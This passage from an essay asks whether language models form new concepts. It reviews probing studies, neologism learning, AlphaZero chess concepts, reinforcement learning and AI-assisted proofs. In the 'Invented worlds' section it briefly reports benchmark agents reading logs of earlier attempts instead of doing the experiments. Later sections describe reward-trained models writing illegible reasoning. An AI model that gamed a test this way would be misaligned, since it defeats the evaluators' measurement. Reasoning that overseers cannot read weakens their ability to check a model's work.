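The model's accuracy fell to chance in every case except relativity, where the shape of the formula revealed the answer. Relativity is therefore especially unsuitable for a disguised test, because any version with enough mathematics to be solvable is still recognisable.

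The paper says the model scored highly because it recognised the episodes. But the model also did well on the two made-up cases when their names were left in, and it can't have read about those. Names evidently helped it understand the cases as well as recognise them. A test can therefore be unfair if the disguise leaves in enough for the model to remember the answer, or if it removes information that a scientist would have had.

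Another option is to test a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training text, as the machine-learning researcher Thomas Wolf proposed in 2025. The model can then be a strong one, and the discovery does not need to be disguised. But discoveries comparable to special relativity are rare, and each is usable only until the next generation of models is trained on text about it.

### Invented worlds

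Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into three rough categories. The first is new solutions and predictions, such as AlphaFold's predictions of how proteins fold. The second is new equations or laws, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter that an AI system found in data. The third is new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. As of July 2026, they had found no discovery of the third kind made by an AI.

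In their view, the hard part is judging which new ideas are worth years of work. They don't think models lack creativity, and they point to results such as an AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Leading physicists, they argue, have a feeling for which ideas are worth pursuing but rarely write it down, so models have little text to learn it from. This argument is about something missing from the training text, but it concerns skill at choosing ideas rather than the ability to form a concept. It also overlooks how much indirect evidence the scientific literature contains, since it records which ideas people pursued and what became of many of them, though it includes far fewer of the failures.

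Shalyt and colleagues also argue that next-token prediction and later training smooth away unusual ideas in favour of the consensus. This isn't quite right for prediction itself, because a model that predicts well expresses rare opinions about as often as writers do. Sampling at a low temperature removes these opinions, as it removed the players' blunders in the chess experiment, and training that rewards answers most people like can remove them too. But the frequencies in the text are no guide to the probability of an idea that no physicist has expressed.

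As an alternative to historical tests, Shalyt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. Nobody has written about these laws, so a strong modern model can be tested without any risk that it remembers the answer. ARIA (2026), a British government research funding agency, has built benchmarks like this, in which AI agents run experiments in a simulated world to work out its rules. Information could still leak, since some agents in early runs found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing the experiments.

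Such a test can show whether a model can find an unfamiliar law from evidence, which the zero experiment and the Python test could not. It cannot easily show whether a model can form a concept that no person has, because the designers have to program the hidden laws and so build them from concepts people already have. A model that has read widely probably has those concepts too. Shalyt and colleagues suggest the results could also help explain a lack of new discoveries in physics. If AI systems could find simple theories in artificial worlds and rediscover historical ones, but still produced nothing comparable about the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated or too hard to test.

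## Where the concepts inside models differ from human ones

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of its concepts. Models that were certainly trained on text about the concept of zero failed a test for it, and a model can pass a disguised physics test by recognising the formula. Researchers therefore also examine the vectors that a model computes as it processes text.

One approach is to look for a direction among these vectors that separates two kinds of cases. Suppose the vectors for polite requests lie near (3, 1) and those for rude ones near (−3, 1). The two groups differ only in the first number, so the direction that separates them runs along the first axis. As with singular and plural subjects, researchers use probes to find such directions, then shift the model's activity along them to check whether the model uses them.

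Another approach compares the distances between many concepts. One model may have "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (1, 1), while another has them at (7, 5) and (8, 5). The coordinates differ, but the two words are one unit apart in both models. If the distances from "truck" to "cat" and from "truck" to "dog" also match across the models, then the models organise the three concepts in the same way. People can judge how similar two things are, so the same method can compare a model's distances with human judgements.

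### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used this method on base models, which have had only pretraining. Each prompt contained example descriptions paired with the right words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to supply the word. Llama 3 70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example pair and 89.5% of the time with 24.

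In one variation, the prompt paired the same description with a false label, such as a random word. When the prompt contained only this pair, the model repeated the false label. As the researchers added correct pairs for other concepts, the model shifted towards the right word, even though the false label was still in the prompt.

The concepts' vectors also kept nearly the same pattern of similarities whichever example pairs came first. The pattern with 24 pairs correlated at 0.97 with the pattern with 120. Across 67 models, the more accurate ones had similar patterns. The more a model's pattern resembled Llama's, the better the model tended to do on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't show that the shared pattern causes better performance, since larger models with more training data tend to have both.

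The pattern resembled human judgements too. It had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar two words are, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The researchers also predicted how people would rank things on 52 scales, such as animals by speed, with a median correlation of 0.82. In another test, people had picked the odd one out of three pictures, and the model's vectors predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would get 33%, and the most any method could get was about 68%, because people disagreed with one another. The vectors did worst when people had relied on colour or texture.

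This is strong evidence that predicting text can produce much of the structure of human concepts. It is weaker evidence about how models use that structure, because Xu, Zhang and colleagues did not alter the vectors to see what would change. They note that models may not use these representations when writing ordinary text.

### Features that text carries poorly

Colour and texture belong to a wider group of features on which models and people differ. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct connection with the senses or movement. Sensory scales measured, for example, how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and motor scales measured how much they experience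 it by performing an action with a body part, such as the torso.

People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between people. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Model | Trained on images | Other scales (7) | Sensory scales (6) | Motor scales (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
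| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained on images matched people better on scales related to vision. But they may have been larger or better trained, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images. Even with training on images, Gemini did not reach human levels of agreement on the sensory scales.

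The models wrote these ratings, so a low score may reflect an inability to express what a model has learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings. The information may already have been in the models, or the human ratings may have supplied it.

Studies of blind people also bear on what language can teach. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite others in which the colour knowledge of people born blind differed markedly from that of sighted people. These findings are compatible if language teaches how colours relate to one another better than it teaches what colour things are.

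The training text contains many words for colours, smells and movements, so none of the four kinds of absence quite fits these results. A text can contain a word thousands of times and still lack much of what people know about the thing it names, perhaps because people rarely need to write that knowledge down.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Conversely, models may have concepts for which people have no words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines categorize the world differently, and propose coining words for the differences. Their example is a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People called it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that the unit may differ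 from that idea in ways nobody has checked.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between human and machine concepts should widen again once machines surpass people, because people can't yet have the concepts behind abilities they lack. They are answering the objection that better models will come to share human concepts, which would close the gap without new words. The similar patterns across accurate models don't settle this, since the tests used familiar concepts, mostly everyday objects.

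Another objection is that existing words may be able to describe any concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept this, but say the description could be long and awkward. A single word also combines easily with others, as "house" does in "houseboat". If they are right, people could define a machine concept even if they have no word for it.

A later paper tested this idea. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small model that had already learned to follow instructions. Their method had three steps:

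1. Add a new token to the vocabulary, and start it with the vector of an existing word that has nothing to do with the intended meaning.
2. Collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. Pair each with an answer that has the intended quality and an ordinary answer that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new word's vector to make the first kind of answer more likely, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

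They trained words for seven simple qualities, including flattery, brevity and being wrong. On average, using the new word moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training answers. Since only one vector changed, the word must have triggered something the model could already do. In this respect it resembles the vector that linked "City 50337" to Paris.

### What the model says a new word means

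Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then asked the model what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. For the word that produced wrong answers, the model described answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning. The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the new word. Summaries of the model's answers to 12 questions about each word moved its behaviour 83% of the way on average, nearly as far as the words themselves did.

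A description can pass this check without being accurate. The summary for the wrong-answer word was an instruction to give random words, misspellings and unfinished sentences. Following it produced answers that scored as more wrong than those in the training data, but the training answers were wrong in a different way.

In an informal experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word to produce one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. Gemma's suggestions included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" achieved about 65% of the reduction needed to match them. The same request shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because people see no relation between them, but they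 have similar effects on models.

"Lack" may be less alien than it looks, because a person asked for "a lack answer" might guess that it should leave things out. Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google, so they may share training data and its quirks. The other synonyms suggest a further explanation, as the table shows.

| Quality that the new word produced | Word whose vector it started from | Some synonyms that Gemma gave |
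|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, identical |
| One-sentence answers | accurate | statement, declaration, record |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivalled, unique |
| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little |

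"Solitary" and "lone" have nothing to do with using the word "like", but they are close in meaning to "single", the word that vector started from. "Exact" and "precise" are also close to "accurate". So some of the odd synonyms probably come from the starting point. Most of them also had weak effects. The first synonym on each list moved the model's behaviour only 25% of the way on average.

People had words for all seven qualities. Another new word came closest to a machine concept. The researchers trained it to make Gemma produce answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. A person can understand that definition but would have trouble writing such an answer on purpose. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it had only five examples in the prompt.

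But Gemma may have learned only that this word calls for a short answer. The researchers trained the word together with one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. Asking only for a short answer produced a more probable one 72% of the time, slightly more often than asking for a probable one. When asked for an answer that was both probable and had more numbers, Gemma gave few short answers, and only 24% of its answers met the test for probability. That was still higher than the 11% achieved with examples in the prompt, so brevity may not be the whole explanation.

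### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

A prompt can also change how a model represents words, without further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They then moved at random between neighbouring words, listing each word they reached. The model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, was given only this list and had to predict the next word, which could be any neighbour of the last one. It would not have learned from human text that "sand" was next to "bird" on this grid.

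As the list grew longer, the vectors for the words came to form a grid. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" had similar vectors in an early layer, as expected for two fruits. In a later layer, they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them.

To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the vectors $h$ of neighbouring words:

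$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose the words apple, sand and bird are in a row, in that order, and each word's vector is a single number. If the vectors start at 0, 5 and 1, $E$, the sum of the squared differences between neighbours, is 25 + 16 = 41. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, $E$ falls to 2. In the experiments, $E$ reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Copying neighbours from earlier in the list could not explain how accuracy rose. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports similar learning on a six-by-six grid, including for test sequences that had not appeared earlier in the prompt.

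Old meanings sometimes persisted. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual order still accounted for the largest differences among the model's vectors, and the new order appeared only in smaller differences. But with enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order.

The grid could be partly a by-product of attention, which mixes in information from nearby words and so might make their vectors similar even if the model didn't use the grid. In a preliminary check, Park and colleagues altered the vectors along the directions that showed the grid, which affected the model's accuracy. This suggests the model uses the grid to predict the next word, but a concept should also be usable in other tasks.

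Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. The researchers call a representation inert for a task if they can read it from the model's activity but it plays no causal role in the model's response. The grids formed as before. The models then saw pairs of words that followed a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two rows below it, and had to apply the rule to another word. On a four-by-four grid, they were right only about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated each word's position, some models were right more than 75% of the time, so the rule was not the main difficulty.

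The models reliably continued a list placed at the start of their own reply, but they struggled when the list was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, even though this added only a short delay. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning, did better at applying rules when the words were in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may not fail in the same ways.

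These experiments show that a model can represent an arrangement that no text contains, but in most cases the models could barely use the representation for inference, so it was not yet a concept. A grid of familiar words is also a new combination of things that people already understand.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

The best evidence for machine concepts that people lack comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without seeing any human games. It was given only the rules and learned by reinforcement learning, playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could still be predicted from its internal activity.

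Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. From a given position, AlphaZero explores many possible lines of play and selects one. The researchers searched for a direction in its activity along which the selected line scored higher than the rejected lines at every step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. They favoured directions that involved few of the network's units.

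Most of the directions they found were not useful. To test each one, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating the supposed concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also rejected 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. This second filter is a weak test of novelty because the directions came from AlphaZero's games and would tend to match them better anyway.

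Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles of the same kinds. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

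In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which allowed a later queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster had put the bishop on its final square immediately, which is more natural but makes the sacrifice fail. Schut and colleagues say that players already knew the separate ideas but that the way AlphaZero combined them was new.

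The study had no control group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tests whether such directions affect play. Pushing AlphaZero's activity along a direction improved its results on puzzles about the matching concept. But that test used concepts people had already labelled, so it supports the method more than it supports any particular new concept.

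The AlphaZero study suggests that a neural network can have useful concepts that experts lack, and that people can learn them from examples without a name or a definition. It doesn't show that predicting text would produce such concepts. AlphaZero could play out an unusual plan and discover that it wins, whereas pretraining rewards a language model only for matching what people wrote.

### Telling a new concept from an artefact

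If researchers find a direction in a language model that no human word describes, it could be a concept, an accident of one training run, or a mixture of familiar concepts that their method failed to separate. Looking at the texts that activate it most strongly isn't enough to tell which, because people are good at finding a theme in almost any collection of texts.

Retraining the model from different random weights would help rule out an accident, since a useful distinction should usually reappear in some form. Shifting the model's activity along the direction should also change the output more than an equally large shift in a random direction. But these checks can't rule out a quirk that several models share. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer. Such a weakness could have reliable effects in several models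 without being a concept.

The direction should therefore also help with tasks other than the one that revealed it, which the grids mostly failed to do. A stricter test would rely on facts left out of training. For the two diseases that doctors called by one name, researchers could take the two groups of patients that a model's activity separated and check whether their preserved blood samples differed. A difference would show that the model had detected something real.

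Researchers could test whether only the word was missing by giving one group of people the best available description in existing words and another group a set of examples, then having both sort new cases. If the first group did as well as the model, people could already define the concept. If only the second group did, people might have to learn the concept from examples, as children learn addition, or the description might have been poor. If neither group could learn it, researchers could not tell whether the concept was too difficult for people or an artefact.

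## What training by reward adds to prediction

AlphaZero learned its unusual chess plans because training rewarded the ones that won. Language models now go through a similar stage after pretraining, which makes it harder to tell whether prediction alone produced their recent achievements. The computer scientist Hector Zenil told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that the systems solving decades-old mathematical problems "are no longer LLMs on their own", because developers connect them to programs that apply formal logic. A sceptic can therefore accept all of AI's achievements in 2026 and still maintain that prediction on human text would not have been enough.

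### How reward reweights a model's outputs

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores each one. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training algorithm then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

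Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result of training then has a simple form. If the original model gives an answer $y$ the probability $p_0(y)$, and the answer's reward is $r(y)$, its new probability is

$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^5$, or about 148. If every other answer scores 0, a correct answer that started at 1% rises to 60%. One that started at one in a trillion is still rarer than one in six billion.

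Even that small gain requires the model to write the answer during training. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each attempt, and the model makes 64,000 attempts at the problem, the answer has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once. An answer that never appears earns no reward, so nothing in training directly makes the model more likely to write it.

Rewards for other answers can still help the model find a rare one, because the same weights produce all of them. Suppose a solution needs two steps, and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It will complete both about once in 10,000 attempts, so a batch of 64 attempts will almost never contain a success. If the model first learns from easier problems to get one of the steps right 90% of the time, the batch has a 44% chance of containing a success. The set of answers that reward can reinforce therefore grows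 during training.

Reward also changes what counts as a good output. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one that no person would have thought of. This is why Silver and Sutton expect so much from trial and error.

### What the original model could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested whether reward adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model has made $n$ attempts and $c$ of them were correct, the estimate is

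$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to pick three attempts include no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

A model can improve on this measure for small $k$ and get worse for large $k$. In the invented example below, training makes the model much better at problem A but eliminates its rare successes on problem B.

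| Model | Success per attempt, A | Success per attempt, B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, a smaller base model and its trained version both solved the same 19 at least once. The base model also solved four others, while the trained version solved no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions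 more efficiently but narrows their range.

With so many attempts, a model can get some answers right by luck. Answers in that contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,000 tries. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to some of the hardest problems and found sound reasoning for most of them. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass tests. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent contest problems, even with many attempts.

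### Longer training and combined skills

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions. On some of the puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made, while the trained model succeeded nearly every time. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests that the original model already handled well, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems, as Yue and colleagues had found.

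This is good evidence that reward can add abilities, at least if "ability" means something a model does in a realistic number of attempts. But the original model had already learned from another model's worked reasoning, so this doesn't compare training by reward with prediction on human text alone.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model functions that transform strings of letters. If one function reverses a string and another doubles its first letter, applying them in turn changes "cat" to "tac" and then to "ttac". The researchers then rewarded the model for solving problems that combined two functions. It learned to combine functions in new ways, including chains longer than any it had trained on. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

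So reward can teach a general skill of combining known operations, which imitation of the same material may fail to teach. But the model already knew every operation in the chain, so this experiment is about missing combinations, not concepts that nobody could define from the training text.

### Writing that only the score shapes

A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalize reasoning that people can't read. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that the company made by training a base model with reinforcement learning, without first showing it example conversations. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, such as English and Chinese.

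For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. If the question is in English and 90 of 100 words in the reasoning are English, the reward is 0.9. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy. The drop in accuracy may mean that mixing languages was useful, or only that training now had two goals. Bilingual people also mix languages, so the practice has some precedent in human use.

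*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models. All except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, before giving a readable answer. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions.

Jose tested whether the illegible text helped by making models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, and accuracy fell by 53%. But when models answered the same question many times, their less legible attempts were no more accurate than the others. Deleting the strange passages also deletes any useful numbers or words within them and leaves gaps in the model's argument. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that something in the deleted text mattered, but not that the model was using a new language. A stricter test would replace each passage with a plain English paraphrase.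 If accuracy recovered, the passages would have contained ordinary reasoning in an odd form.

Chatbots have also developed a conversational style that people don't use with one another. Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* gives the example of a user who types "I hate Beth!" ChatGPT replies that the feeling is valid and that it is there to listen, then asks what is going on. In a real conversation, nobody could get through a reply that long without being interrupted. When the user asks "What's Beth's deal?!", ChatGPT responds with a bulleted list of the people Beth might be.

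The essay attributes this to training on written and scripted language instead of everyday talk. That is probably part of the reason, but people don't usually write this way either. A base model might as easily continue "I hate Beth!" with the next line of a story about two sisters. Later training on model conversations and on replies that raters preferred seems likely to be another cause, though testing this would require comparing the same model's replies before and after that training. The individual phrases are familiar from counselling and customer service, so mostly their combination and setting are new.

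### A formula for gluons

The research results of 2026 are better evidence of useful novelty, because specialists can check whether a formula or a proof is right. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* describes a result in theoretical physics about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes when gluons interact, and many had presumed that one kind of gluon amplitude was always zero.

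Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara thought otherwise. Guevara had worked out an extremely complicated expression for these amplitudes, but the three could not simplify it, even with an earlier version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro then proposed a simple answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it correct after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent a week breaking down the solution and checking it by hand.

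The physicists had therefore supplied the complicated expression and the main physical idea, that the amplitudes need not be zero. The models used existing physical concepts to find a formula that nobody had written. Strominger said that the group might have found a clever trick the next day or might never have found one. The result is useful and new, but it gives little reason to think that the models formed a new physical concept.

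Models can also succeed by finding an existing method. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI who worked on the gluon result, had earlier asked ChatGPT for help with an equation about the magnetic fields around pulsars. It solved the problem with a formula from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s. Someone who didn't know the journal might have thought ChatGPT had invented the formula.

### Old methods in a new proof

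On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard some calculations are. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Both become much longer sums for larger tables. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that a 13-by-13 table gives more than six billion terms. Determinants have a shortcut, and the question was whether permanents have one too.

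Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains the answer. Anthropic's paper proves that any method using only additions and multiplications needs at least about

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

steps for an $n$-by-$n$ table, where $c$ is a positive constant. A shortcut would need at most some fixed power of $n$. If we ignore the constant and use logarithms to base 2, the bound equals $n^{10}$ when $\log n$ is 1,000 and $n^{100}$ when $\log n$ is a million. It eventually exceeds every fixed power.

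The proof uses mostly old techniques. According to Fortnow, it divides the problem into two cases using a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory from the 1980s that grew out of work on fast matrix multiplication. It handles one case with an argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite string of digits. Diagonalization builds a new string that differs from the first string on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so the new string can't be on the list.

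After a first look, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives a similar description of both companies' proofs. Each begins with a highly nontrivial step that compresses the problem and ends with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither follows the algebraic geometry programme that specialists had spent years on. The models apparently adapted and combined known methods instead, though the compression step may contain a more original idea.

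Fortnow doubts that this will extend to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick way to find them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says the problem requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he doesn't expect people to find a proof in his lifetime either. A commenter replied that someone a few centuries ago could have said the same about the best way to stack spheres, which people eventually proved with techniques that didn't yet exist then. Aaronson won't guess whether a proof will take a day or a year.

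Selection also affects which problems appear among the published solutions. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, and *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. If some open problems need only a new arrangement of known methods and others need a new theory, the solved ones probably come disproportionately from the first group.

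### A code that nobody had thought of

One of those 372 results looks more like the invention of a new mathematical object. It proves the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to compute even a slightly better approximation than known methods give. The proof relies on a code, which spreads a message over many symbols so that errors can be detected. The simplest codes repeat each symbol, writing 101 as 111000111, so that one wrong digit stands out.

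The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving this conjecture for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the codes researchers in the field normally use, and called it "alien craziness". She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

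These were her first impressions of a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help. If they are right, the model defined something useful that was in no human text and used it in a long chain of inference, which would meet the requirements for a concept. Since the paper defines the concept, it would still be definable in existing mathematical terms. The result would therefore show that a model can go beyond the concepts people have written about, but not that it can go beyond what their language can define.

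### A correct proof that nobody yet understands

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis that November, in 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed and that a second, independently written checker found no errors.

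Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated. The polynomial $(x-1)^3$ has the root 1 three times, and we can tell that the root is repeated because the derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative in the ordinary sense, so the proof needed a substitute.

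The substitute is a long chain of theta lifts, which are established ways of turning a function with one symmetry into a function with another. Each lift imitates multiplicity. Alpöge chose the general approach, which combined two quite different ideas from a simpler problem, and he says Claude then took it much further. For a sum over primes of length $X$, Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or about a thousand for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expects this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

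The other tools listed in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also come from established theories, including Galois representations and bounds of a type used in Iwasawa theory. From these descriptions, the proof sounds closer to Tao's new connection than to a new type of mathematics. But Alpöge also says some of the ideas from the simpler problem are new. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating says that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result mostly combined things people had toyed with, while this one seems at first glance to have "completely different ingredients". James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

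The form of the proof makes the question hard to answer. Claude's ordinary-language description of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with several AI models, relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove in conventional terms. The code could contain a new concept, perhaps one without a name, and finding it would resemble the search for machine concepts in AlphaZero.

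### Whether solving a problem requires a new concept

Until recently, solving a famous problem was reliable evidence of new ideas, because people had already tried the obvious ones. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields Medal winners argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They worry that solving problems very quickly could damage the slower work of isolating new methods, connecting them with earlier ones and teaching them.

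Their distinction matters here because a system that can search for days and write millions of lines may solve a problem without the shorter explanation a person would have needed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". A solution therefore shows that an AI system can reach a new, correct result, but one has to examine the proof to find out whether the system formed a new concept to get there.

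Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with part of this. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he replies that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before, for example when proofs became too long for any one person to absorb. Mathematicians may need to work together to interpret what AI systems produce, as they already do with some human proofs. If so, the fact that no one has yet recognised a concept in the Riemann proof is weak evidence that it contains none.

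### How much of the credit belongs to prediction

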